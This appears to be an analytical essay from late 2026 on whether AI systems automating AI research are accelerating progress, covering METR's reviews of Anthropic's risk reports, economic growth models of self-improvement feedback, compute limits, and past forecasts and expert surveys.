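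In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, badly framed questions and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

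Much of the other evidence in February was also not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR was reassured mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field.

The question had become more pressing by August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased model codenamed Model 2 and revised the threshold at which Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the report's public version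 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has not accepted this. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on its own analysis of its speed and where it stands under the policy.

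Neither threshold is enough to tell whether runaway progress is about to begin, because a company can cross an early-warning threshold when AI doubles the speed of its research once, and then stay at that speed. The reviews are more useful as evidence of how reliable the public record is. In METR's view, Anthropic had twice left out or understated something important in its accounts of automated research, and outsiders could learn this only because METR had seen the internal data.

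### Well-specified tasks at a single company

METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the AECI consists largely of verifiable tasks. Agents do far better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended research. If Anthropic has trained its models more intensively on such tasks, the AECI could grow twice as fast while other abilities improved at their old rate. METR lists this among the main reasons its estimate may be too high, and says it is even less certain about broader tasks.

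Its estimate could also be too low. METR notes that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Some growth rates had also increased recently, which affects a full-year average only slightly. And the interviews, unlike the benchmarks, concerned real work at the company, though they are weaker evidence because people who use AI every day find it hard to estimate how they would have worked without it.

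The estimate of a 1.9-times acceleration also depends on its baseline, which is Anthropic's rate of progress between 2023 and 2025. METR suspects that the company may have progressed unusually slowly in those years. If its normal rate was 30% higher, the acceleration relative to normal is about 1.5 times. However, Anthropic staff were already using AI during the later part of that period, so the baseline includes some uplift from AI. A comparison with a company that had no AI help would show a larger gain.

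No outside group has published a comparable study of another company. OpenAI's task data show how often people have to help a model with a task, while METR's index shows how quickly the finished models improve. Naam found almost no change in the horizon over seven months in OpenAI's data, which seems to conflict with METR's result. Both could be right if researchers get much more done with AI but still have to correct it as often as before, because they give it more ambitious work.

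Anthropic may also be unrepresentative, because it was growing quickly and, if the estimate of 1.4 is a guide, catching up with other companies. For a forecast of the frontier, this objection is strong while Anthropic is behind but weaker once it leads, because the frontier then advances at Anthropic's speed, even if AI has done little to speed up its competitors.

### Delegation and automation

Arvind Narayanan made a more general objection in September 2026, arguing that delegating tasks is not the same as automating research. A researcher who hands over the coding, the experiments and the first draft still chooses the question, notices when the results make no sense and decides what to try next. Even if researchers delegated 90% of their tasks, that would not show whether AI can take over these decisions.

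In Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, while the share it completed autonomously stayed at zero. If people delegate the easiest work first, the remaining work will be harder to delegate, and the early trend will be a poor guide to how quickly the last of it will be automated. Todd's extrapolation to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 therefore also depends on the assumption that the decisions people still make will be no harder for AI than the tasks it has already taken over.

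The objection is much weaker against METR's assessment, because METR's estimate depends on how fast the models improve, regardless of who makes the decisions. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But if AI lets the same people test twice as many ideas, progress can accelerate even while people still make all the judgements.

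Delegating work to AI may also improve the decisions people still make themselves. A researcher who learns in a day rather than a week that an idea has failed can abandon it sooner and try more directions in a year. This benefit depends on having enough compute to run the extra experiments, and METR found no sign that a compute shortage would stop progress in the coming year.

The time people spend making decisions limits how much AI assistance can speed up research, and automation would remove that limit. If people's decisions take up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most five times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to make the decisions too, or help people make them faster. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Naam also expects AI to improve itself autonomously at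 some point, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

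## Models of whether AI research by AI speeds up progress

If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, that pace could hold steady, or the better AI that results could raise it again. Economists have built simple models of this feedback, but the models' results depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a share s of a project goes k times as fast with AI, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

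S = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 12, the gain Anthropic's staff reported, the company works twice as fast if s is about 55% and 3.75 times as fast if s is 80%. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the company only 5 times as fast with s at 80%.

When AI speeds up 80% of the work, the other 20% takes three-quarters of the new, shorter schedule. The company would therefore gain more by using AI for more kinds of work than by making it faster at the work it already does. Doubling k, the speedup on that work, from 12 to 24 gives an overall speedup of 4.3 times, while keeping k at 12 and raising s, the share of work AI speeds up, to 90% gives 5.7 times.

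The formula treats s and k as fixed. If faster research produces a better AI, both can rise, and the company's research speeds up again. Working out whether this continues requires a model of growth.

### When progress feeds on itself

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. When A doubles, the same model takes half the compute. In a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, A grows at the rate

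g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and λ is the return to effort. λ is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and c is the underlying productivity of research.

Now suppose AI does the research, so that effort rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

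g = c × A^(λ − β)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes four months.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10% shorter | 2.6 months | 16 months |
| 0 | the same | 4 months | 20 months |
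| −0.5 | 41% longer | 16 months | 45 months |

Even in the last case, A grows 32-fold in under four years. Progress can be very fast while the feedback is fading.

A jump in speed also reveals little about λ and β, because a rise in c has the same effect at first. If better management or tools doubled c, every doubling of A would take half as long, but the ratio between one doubling time and the next would not change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1. The paper adds that the number need not pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability.

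When λ exceeds β, the equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time, partly because it leaves out the time each cycle of the loop takes. In the first row of the table, the twentieth doubling would take about 17 days, during which developers would have to find the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per cycle, or "generation time", rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth could still be faster than exponential.

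### Returns to research effort

Nicholas Bloom's team reported in 2020 that output per researcher had fallen in fields outside AI, which means that β is positive. People often cite this finding as evidence against runaway progress, but it doesn't rule out such progress, because λ could be larger than β.

The ratio of the two is easier to estimate than either one. If A grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so

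λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If an industry's technology doubles every two years while its research effort doubles every ten, ideas are getting harder to find, but λ/β is 5. Progress would accelerate if effort began to rise in proportion to the technology.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collect the estimates for AI. They assume that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold and computing capacity about 3.3-fold. The growth of efficiency is more disputed. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency in initial training triples each year, but Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress, especially for small models. Whitfill and colleagues put the gain across all stages of development at 3.5-fold, while Ho later put it at tenfold. According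 to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the gain at individual companies at about fourfold.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | λ/β if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, initial training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
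| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Amodei, individual companies | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Ho, all stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from them whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. Researchers usually measure efficiency as the part of progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, and since 2024 outsiders have had only rough figures for the compute used to build models. Any error in those figures causes an error in the estimate.

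Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from the historical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The higher estimates in the table support this and the lower ones contradict it.

Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) summarises a November analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They also fitted a growth model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. However, as in Bloom's industries, rising costs show that β is positive but don't establish whether it exceeds λ.

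λ may also be lower for AI agents than for people. As Smith recounts, Naam argued in a follow-up post that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many agents would make progress only ten times as fast. Copies of one model may be especially likely to try the same things.

### When experiments need scarce computing power

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with the quality of the software. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not create more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the final training runs of its models used only 10%.

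Suppose effort combines AI labour, which grows with A, and experimental compute, E:

R = A^a × E^(1 − a)

If E stays fixed, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(aλ − β), so progress accelerates only if aλ is greater than β. If a is one half, λ must be more than twice β, and only the tenfold estimate in the table meets this condition.

This version still allows a company to compensate for scarce chips by thinking more, such as by choosing its experiments more carefully. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, research effort has a ceiling. The bottleneck formula at the start of this section describes this case, with s as the weight of AI labour and k as the amount of AI labour relative to before. When s is one half, adding AI researchers can at most double total effort. With fixed compute, growth eventually slows whatever the values of λ and β.

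In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one input can replace the other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a model to it. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

It is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. If small models can answer most questions, a company can run more experiments each year on the chips it has. If useful experiments have to stay near the size of the largest models, each one needs four to five times as much compute every year, so a stock of chips that grows 3.3-fold a year would allow fewer of them.

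Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more labour and others more compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A loop that is not yet self-sustaining

The estimates of λ/β concern research that AI has taken over completely. To describe the present, when people and AI work together, Cunningham and colleagues also need to know how much a better model adds to research effort. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would speed up even if staff numbers, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. That depends on the strength of the loop, written here as

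q = (λ/β) × u × v

Acceleration is self-sustaining if q is greater than 1. The three factors are:

- λ/β, the return to research, which they set at 1.
- u, the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the ECI.
- v, the number of ECI points a company gets from more efficient software. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

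With these values, q passes 1 when u reaches about 0.15, which means one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, which puts q at about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

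A loop of this strength could still have a large effect. One unit of progress improves the AI enough to add another q units, those add q² more, and so on. When q is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − q), or about 2.3 for a q of 0.56. If staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its speed without the loop.

The result holds under the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth. The threshold stays at about 12%, above the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, once v is lowered to fit the public index. If v stayed at 6.5, the estimate would raise λ/β to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. But tenfold growth in efficiency and 4.5-fold growth in training compute would then raise the index by about 25 points a year, and the public index has risen by only 14 or 15. If efficiency does grow tenfold, each gain must be worth fewer points,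 which means a lower v.

A more serious weakness is that u is an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, u over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. But engineers' labour is only part of research, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research overall.

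In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better models bring in, which pays for more chips and data. This feedback is slower, but it adds to the total, so the whole system could accelerate even if the software loop alone stayed below 1.

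### Whether the loop must be five to ten times stronger

*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger. That puts q between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 implied by the engineers' reports.

A second way to estimate u can produce Naam's range. Cunningham and colleagues show that under certain assumptions u equals γ × S. S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers, and γ compares the value of improving those models with the value of running more copies. Older studies put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, which means one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. If S is 10%, u is between 0.015 and 0.03, and the loop has to be about 5 to 10 times stronger.

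No company has published S, so the 10% is only an illustration. At the upper value of γ, the loop would become self-sustaining once AI researchers took up about half of research spending. At the lower value, even the entire budget would not quite be enough.

The engineers' fourfold gain can lead to a similar answer. If engineering labour makes up between a third and a half of research, and the rest goes no faster, the bottleneck formula gives an overall gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain requires a loop 5 to 9 times stronger. Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable for the data available in September, but it could soon be out of date. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share was 1% or less at the start.

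METR's November assessment of Anthropic offers a test, because the formula 1/(1 − q) converts a measured speed-up into a loop strength, q. For every case, the table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's tentative estimate for the main case.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up from AI | Loop strength q | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 |
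| METR, low end of its range | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, from engineers' reports | 2.3 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Naam's range is consistent with only the low end of METR's. If METR's main estimate is right, he underestimated the loop's strength by a factor of two to four but was right that it could not sustain itself. Smith also lists among Naam's reasons that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but less than six weeks after the post, METR reported such a sign in Anthropic's unreleased models.

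The conversion assumes that progress has settled at its new speed. Anthropic used AI more and more during the year, so the effect of the latest models may not fully show yet, and the true q could be higher than 0.4. A loop that had just passed 1 might also look like a twofold speed-up at first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a naive extrapolation in which full self-improvement is less than a year away. That would require the loop to keep getting stronger, and a single estimate of its average effect can't show whether it will.

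The staff polls suggest that the threshold is still some way off. The reported gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. Even if both answers were accurate and applied to research as a whole, that doubling would exceed the threshold only if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better. Anthropic gains 4.5 points in about two months at 1.9 times its old rate, and the polls were a few months apart, so the improvement was probably larger.

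### Compute, chips and power

The loop is still too weak to sustain itself, so progress depends heavily on inputs from outside it. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the gain is about 17 ECI points a year, with compute contributing 10. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would drop below 12 points, and efficiency would have to improve almost sevenfold a year to make up the difference.

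Chips may be less of a limit than older data suggested. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that computing capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, but the newer estimate is 3.3-fold. At the newer rate, a single training run would need the whole stock of chips in roughly 9 to 19 years, rather than 5 to 7. This assumes that chip factories and power supplies can keep up.

Power, capital and local politics could all limit how much AI research by AI speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects worth $85 billion had fallen through over three years. Money would become a limit later. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but spending on AI can't grow several times faster than the economy indefinitely.

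A shortage of compute might also reduce the benefit of better software. Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains in efficiency have been larger for large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is ability and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising it further achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. Automated researchers could then discover better methods faster than companies could use them. The pattern may have a more harmless explanation, though. Companies were building larger models each year, so their researchers had reason to look for methods that work at large scale. With fixed compute they might have found others.

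Developers can also choose to slow down. KSL reports that on 12 September Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

In the growth model, stopping all research for three months delays every later milestone by three months and leaves λ and β unchanged. A pause that covers only large training runs may cause less delay, because researchers can keep improving their methods and apply all the improvements in the next run. METR's data from Anthropic end less than seven weeks after Amodei's appeal, too soon for a change of pace to show clearly in a measure of growth over a year.

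### Engineering and ideas

Nathan Lambert has doubts about what the faster research would produce. He thinks researchers who expect AI to surpass them are reacting to its enormous gains in engineering. The best AI researchers today are known for building and scaling up their ideas in complex computing systems. As coding agents take over that work, he expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution.

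He does expect large engineering gains. Companies have already cut the cost of running a model by roughly 10% to 30% after announcing its price, and he thinks agents will bring efficiency close to the maximum the chips allow. But he expects developers to use up the easy gains within a few years. Further large improvements would require designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such gains could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect engineering can at most double its speed. A similar limit applies if training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one. Cutting the cost of that process by 90% lowers the total cost by 45%, and making it free would save only half. The loop may be self-sustaining for a while and then weaken as the process AI can't improve takes up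 most of the cost.

They also consider a loop that improves only narrow abilities, such as optimising programs and solving tasks with checkable answers. AI could then get better at improving AI without getting much better at the messier work that matters to the wider economy. Lambert similarly forecasts that models may not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and coding.

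Lambert assumes that AI contributes less to ideas than to engineering, and the evidence for this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. Another study, by Trehan and Chopra, found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The flat records in public optimisation contests also suggest that easier engineering has not yet produced many better methods.

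The best reply is that automating engineering can itself be a way to find ideas. Suppose one in a thousand proposals leads to a new kind of learning method. A company that tests 200 a year would find one every five years on average. If agents let it test 2,000 a year, it would find one every six months, even if the proposals were no better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores could find methods that learn from far fewer examples, or that let a model keep learning while people use it, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

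Even optimists think today's models lack these abilities. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that the models lack basic learning capabilities, and that this makes them less productive. He and Lambert therefore disagree less about the models' present weaknesses than about whether AI researchers can fix them.

The reply works best for ideas that can be tested in small, quick experiments. The benefits of a method for learning on the job might appear only after weeks of use, or only in a very large model. Each test would then use scarce compute, and a company that could run only a few would still need someone with the judgement to choose them.

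## Past forecasts and expert surveys

Growth models allow a wide range of speeds, so most people who want a date either extend a trend or ask experts. On benchmarks, forecasts based on trends have so far done better than general expert judgement, though both have often been too low. There is much less evidence on automated research. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to check whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate.

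### Extending benchmark trends

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast what AI could do by 2030. It extrapolated scores on benchmarks where models were already improving, and called the result a minimum because models might also learn tasks that no trend yet covered. The table compares three of its predictions with results up to November 2026.

| Field | Prediction for 2030 | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI writes complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own |
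| Mathematics | AI helps mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs | AI writes formal proofs of major open problems |
| Molecular biology | AI answers open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | No comparable result; mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit in a laboratory trial |

Progress in mathematics has exceeded the forecast by the most. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

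Epoch AI forecast a minimum level of progress, so faster progress doesn't refute its forecast. But it couldn't predict when the most striking results of the following year would arrive, because no trend line yet covered proving new theorems. It had warned that breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict and sometimes come in areas where AI struggles.

The results for software are mixed. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The forecast's deadline is still more than three years away.

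Epoch AI's assumption that AI companies' revenue would keep tripling each year also looks cautious. By Todd's totals, revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and even faster in early 2026.

Cotra also started from a trend when she forecast in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run rate implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance of a horizon between 15 and 40 hours. By May the best measured horizon was at least 16 hours, already past the low end of her range with seven months left. Nobody can grade the forecast precisely, because METR's January tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

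### A scenario graded by its authors

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They started from trends in compute and coding ability, then used judgement to decide how much AI would speed up research on AI. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario allowed 12 months for a gain that took 16, for example, the pace was 75%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, and at about 75% in July, when more data had come in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

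Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grade of their own work depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the category averages, even though these were less flattering.

At 65% of the predicted pace, automated coding would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, counting from April 2025, they would arrive around August 2027 and December 2028. In February, the authors also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay both milestones unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

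Naam objects that the *AI 2027* scenario looks more accurate when compared with benchmarks than with real work. He compared the task lengths in the scenario with OpenAI's internal data. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's real tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's newer figures support him at that success rate but not at lower ones. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the two results for each month gives these rough horizons:

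| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on tests. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the agents improved a lot on long tasks but, according to the fitted curve, much less on short ones. Two results a month are too few for a precise estimate, and researchers may have given the agents different work in October than in March. Still, how accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on which success rate is used. The 80% figure matters more to a company that needs agents to work unattended, while a company that can easily discard failed attempts may find the 50% figure more useful.

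Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario, in 2021, of AI development up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. This is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but a weaker one than it seems, because many people write about the future of AI and readers remember the few who turned out to be right.

### Superforecasters and expert surveys

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have been unusually accurate on a wide range of questions, most of them unrelated to AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system achieved that score in July 2025.

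An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 cases, so a single miss could be bad luck. But the institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its 2026 panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Surveys about general AI are harder to grade because the dates they predict are far off. Sarma and colleagues describe two large surveys of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues conducted in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026, and Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters, continuously updates its predicted dates.

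| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
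| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Between the first two surveys, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people moved 13 years earlier, and the one for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Neither date deserves much confidence if one more year of evidence can change it that much.

The researchers also put full automation 69 years after machines can do every task better than people. Some delay makes sense because employers have to adopt the machines, but part of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

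The Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved later even while benchmark scores rose faster than expected. This can happen when a question requires one system to pass several named tests, because a delay on a single test postpones the whole event, however quickly models improve on the others. Sarma and colleagues find that, over a longer period, surveys, prediction markets and compute-based forecasting models have all moved towards earlier dates. The agreement is some evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected, but the forecasters all watched the same new AI models, so their errors may not be independent.

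### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study on whether automated AI research would triple the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run it, and the participants were 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

METR measured progress by "effective compute", which accounts for both larger training runs and better methods. Growth in effective compute is how many times more compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's methods. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

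The event is a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Each of the two years would therefore need, on average, at least three years' worth of the earlier progress.

The specialists gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be much less informative, since many already expected this by 2027.

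The event had not happened by November 2026, but Anthropic's recent pace is a partial test. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The forecasters' threshold is three years' worth of progress, sustained for two years and measured against an earlier baseline.

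There are at least two ways to allow for that baseline, and they give very different answers:

1. Use a capability index. The public index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, so three times that pace is 24 points. Anthropic's rate of about 26 points a year on its own index would be just enough, if the two indices have comparable units and the earlier rate holds back to 2018.
2. Use effective compute itself. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Three times that pace is 13.5³, or about 2,500-fold a year. With the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, this equals about 51 index points, twice Anthropic's rate.

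The second calculation is closer to METR's definition. To meet it, efficiency would have to improve about 550-fold a year if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, while the highest estimate for recent years is tenfold. However, METR's definition relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge whether two models perform equally well, so no existing measurement could settle the question exactly.

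Both calculations also treat Anthropic as the whole frontier. METR estimated an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included all developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic's acceleration is partly measurement error.

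OpenAI's researchers also report a benefit well short of threefold. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on the researchers' judgement of their team's work, and the resulting models may improve by less.

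### From test scores to practical effects

A forecaster can underestimate benchmark progress and still overestimate its practical effects. Suppose someone predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of 8 hours by the end of the year and that this will be enough to take over a certain job. The horizon reaches 16 hours, but the job requires 160. The forecaster underestimated the horizon by a factor of two, yet AI still needs 3.3 more doublings to do the job.

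To forecast AI's practical effects, forecasters need to estimate both how quickly benchmark scores will rise and what score AI must reach before it can do the work. They have little evidence for the second estimate. They therefore can't conclude from unexpectedly fast benchmark progress that AI will change the economy sooner, or from a disappointing economic effect that models have stopped improving.

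The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

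The group's dates also depend on growth speeding up. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. If that doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028. Shorter doubling times must therefore account for most of the difference, and this relies on assuming how the trend will continue as well as interpreting past data.

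By August the group was criticizing its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift of engineers at AI companies by estimating how quickly uplift minus one doubles. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, so successive doublings would take an uplift of 1.5 to 2, then 3, then 5.

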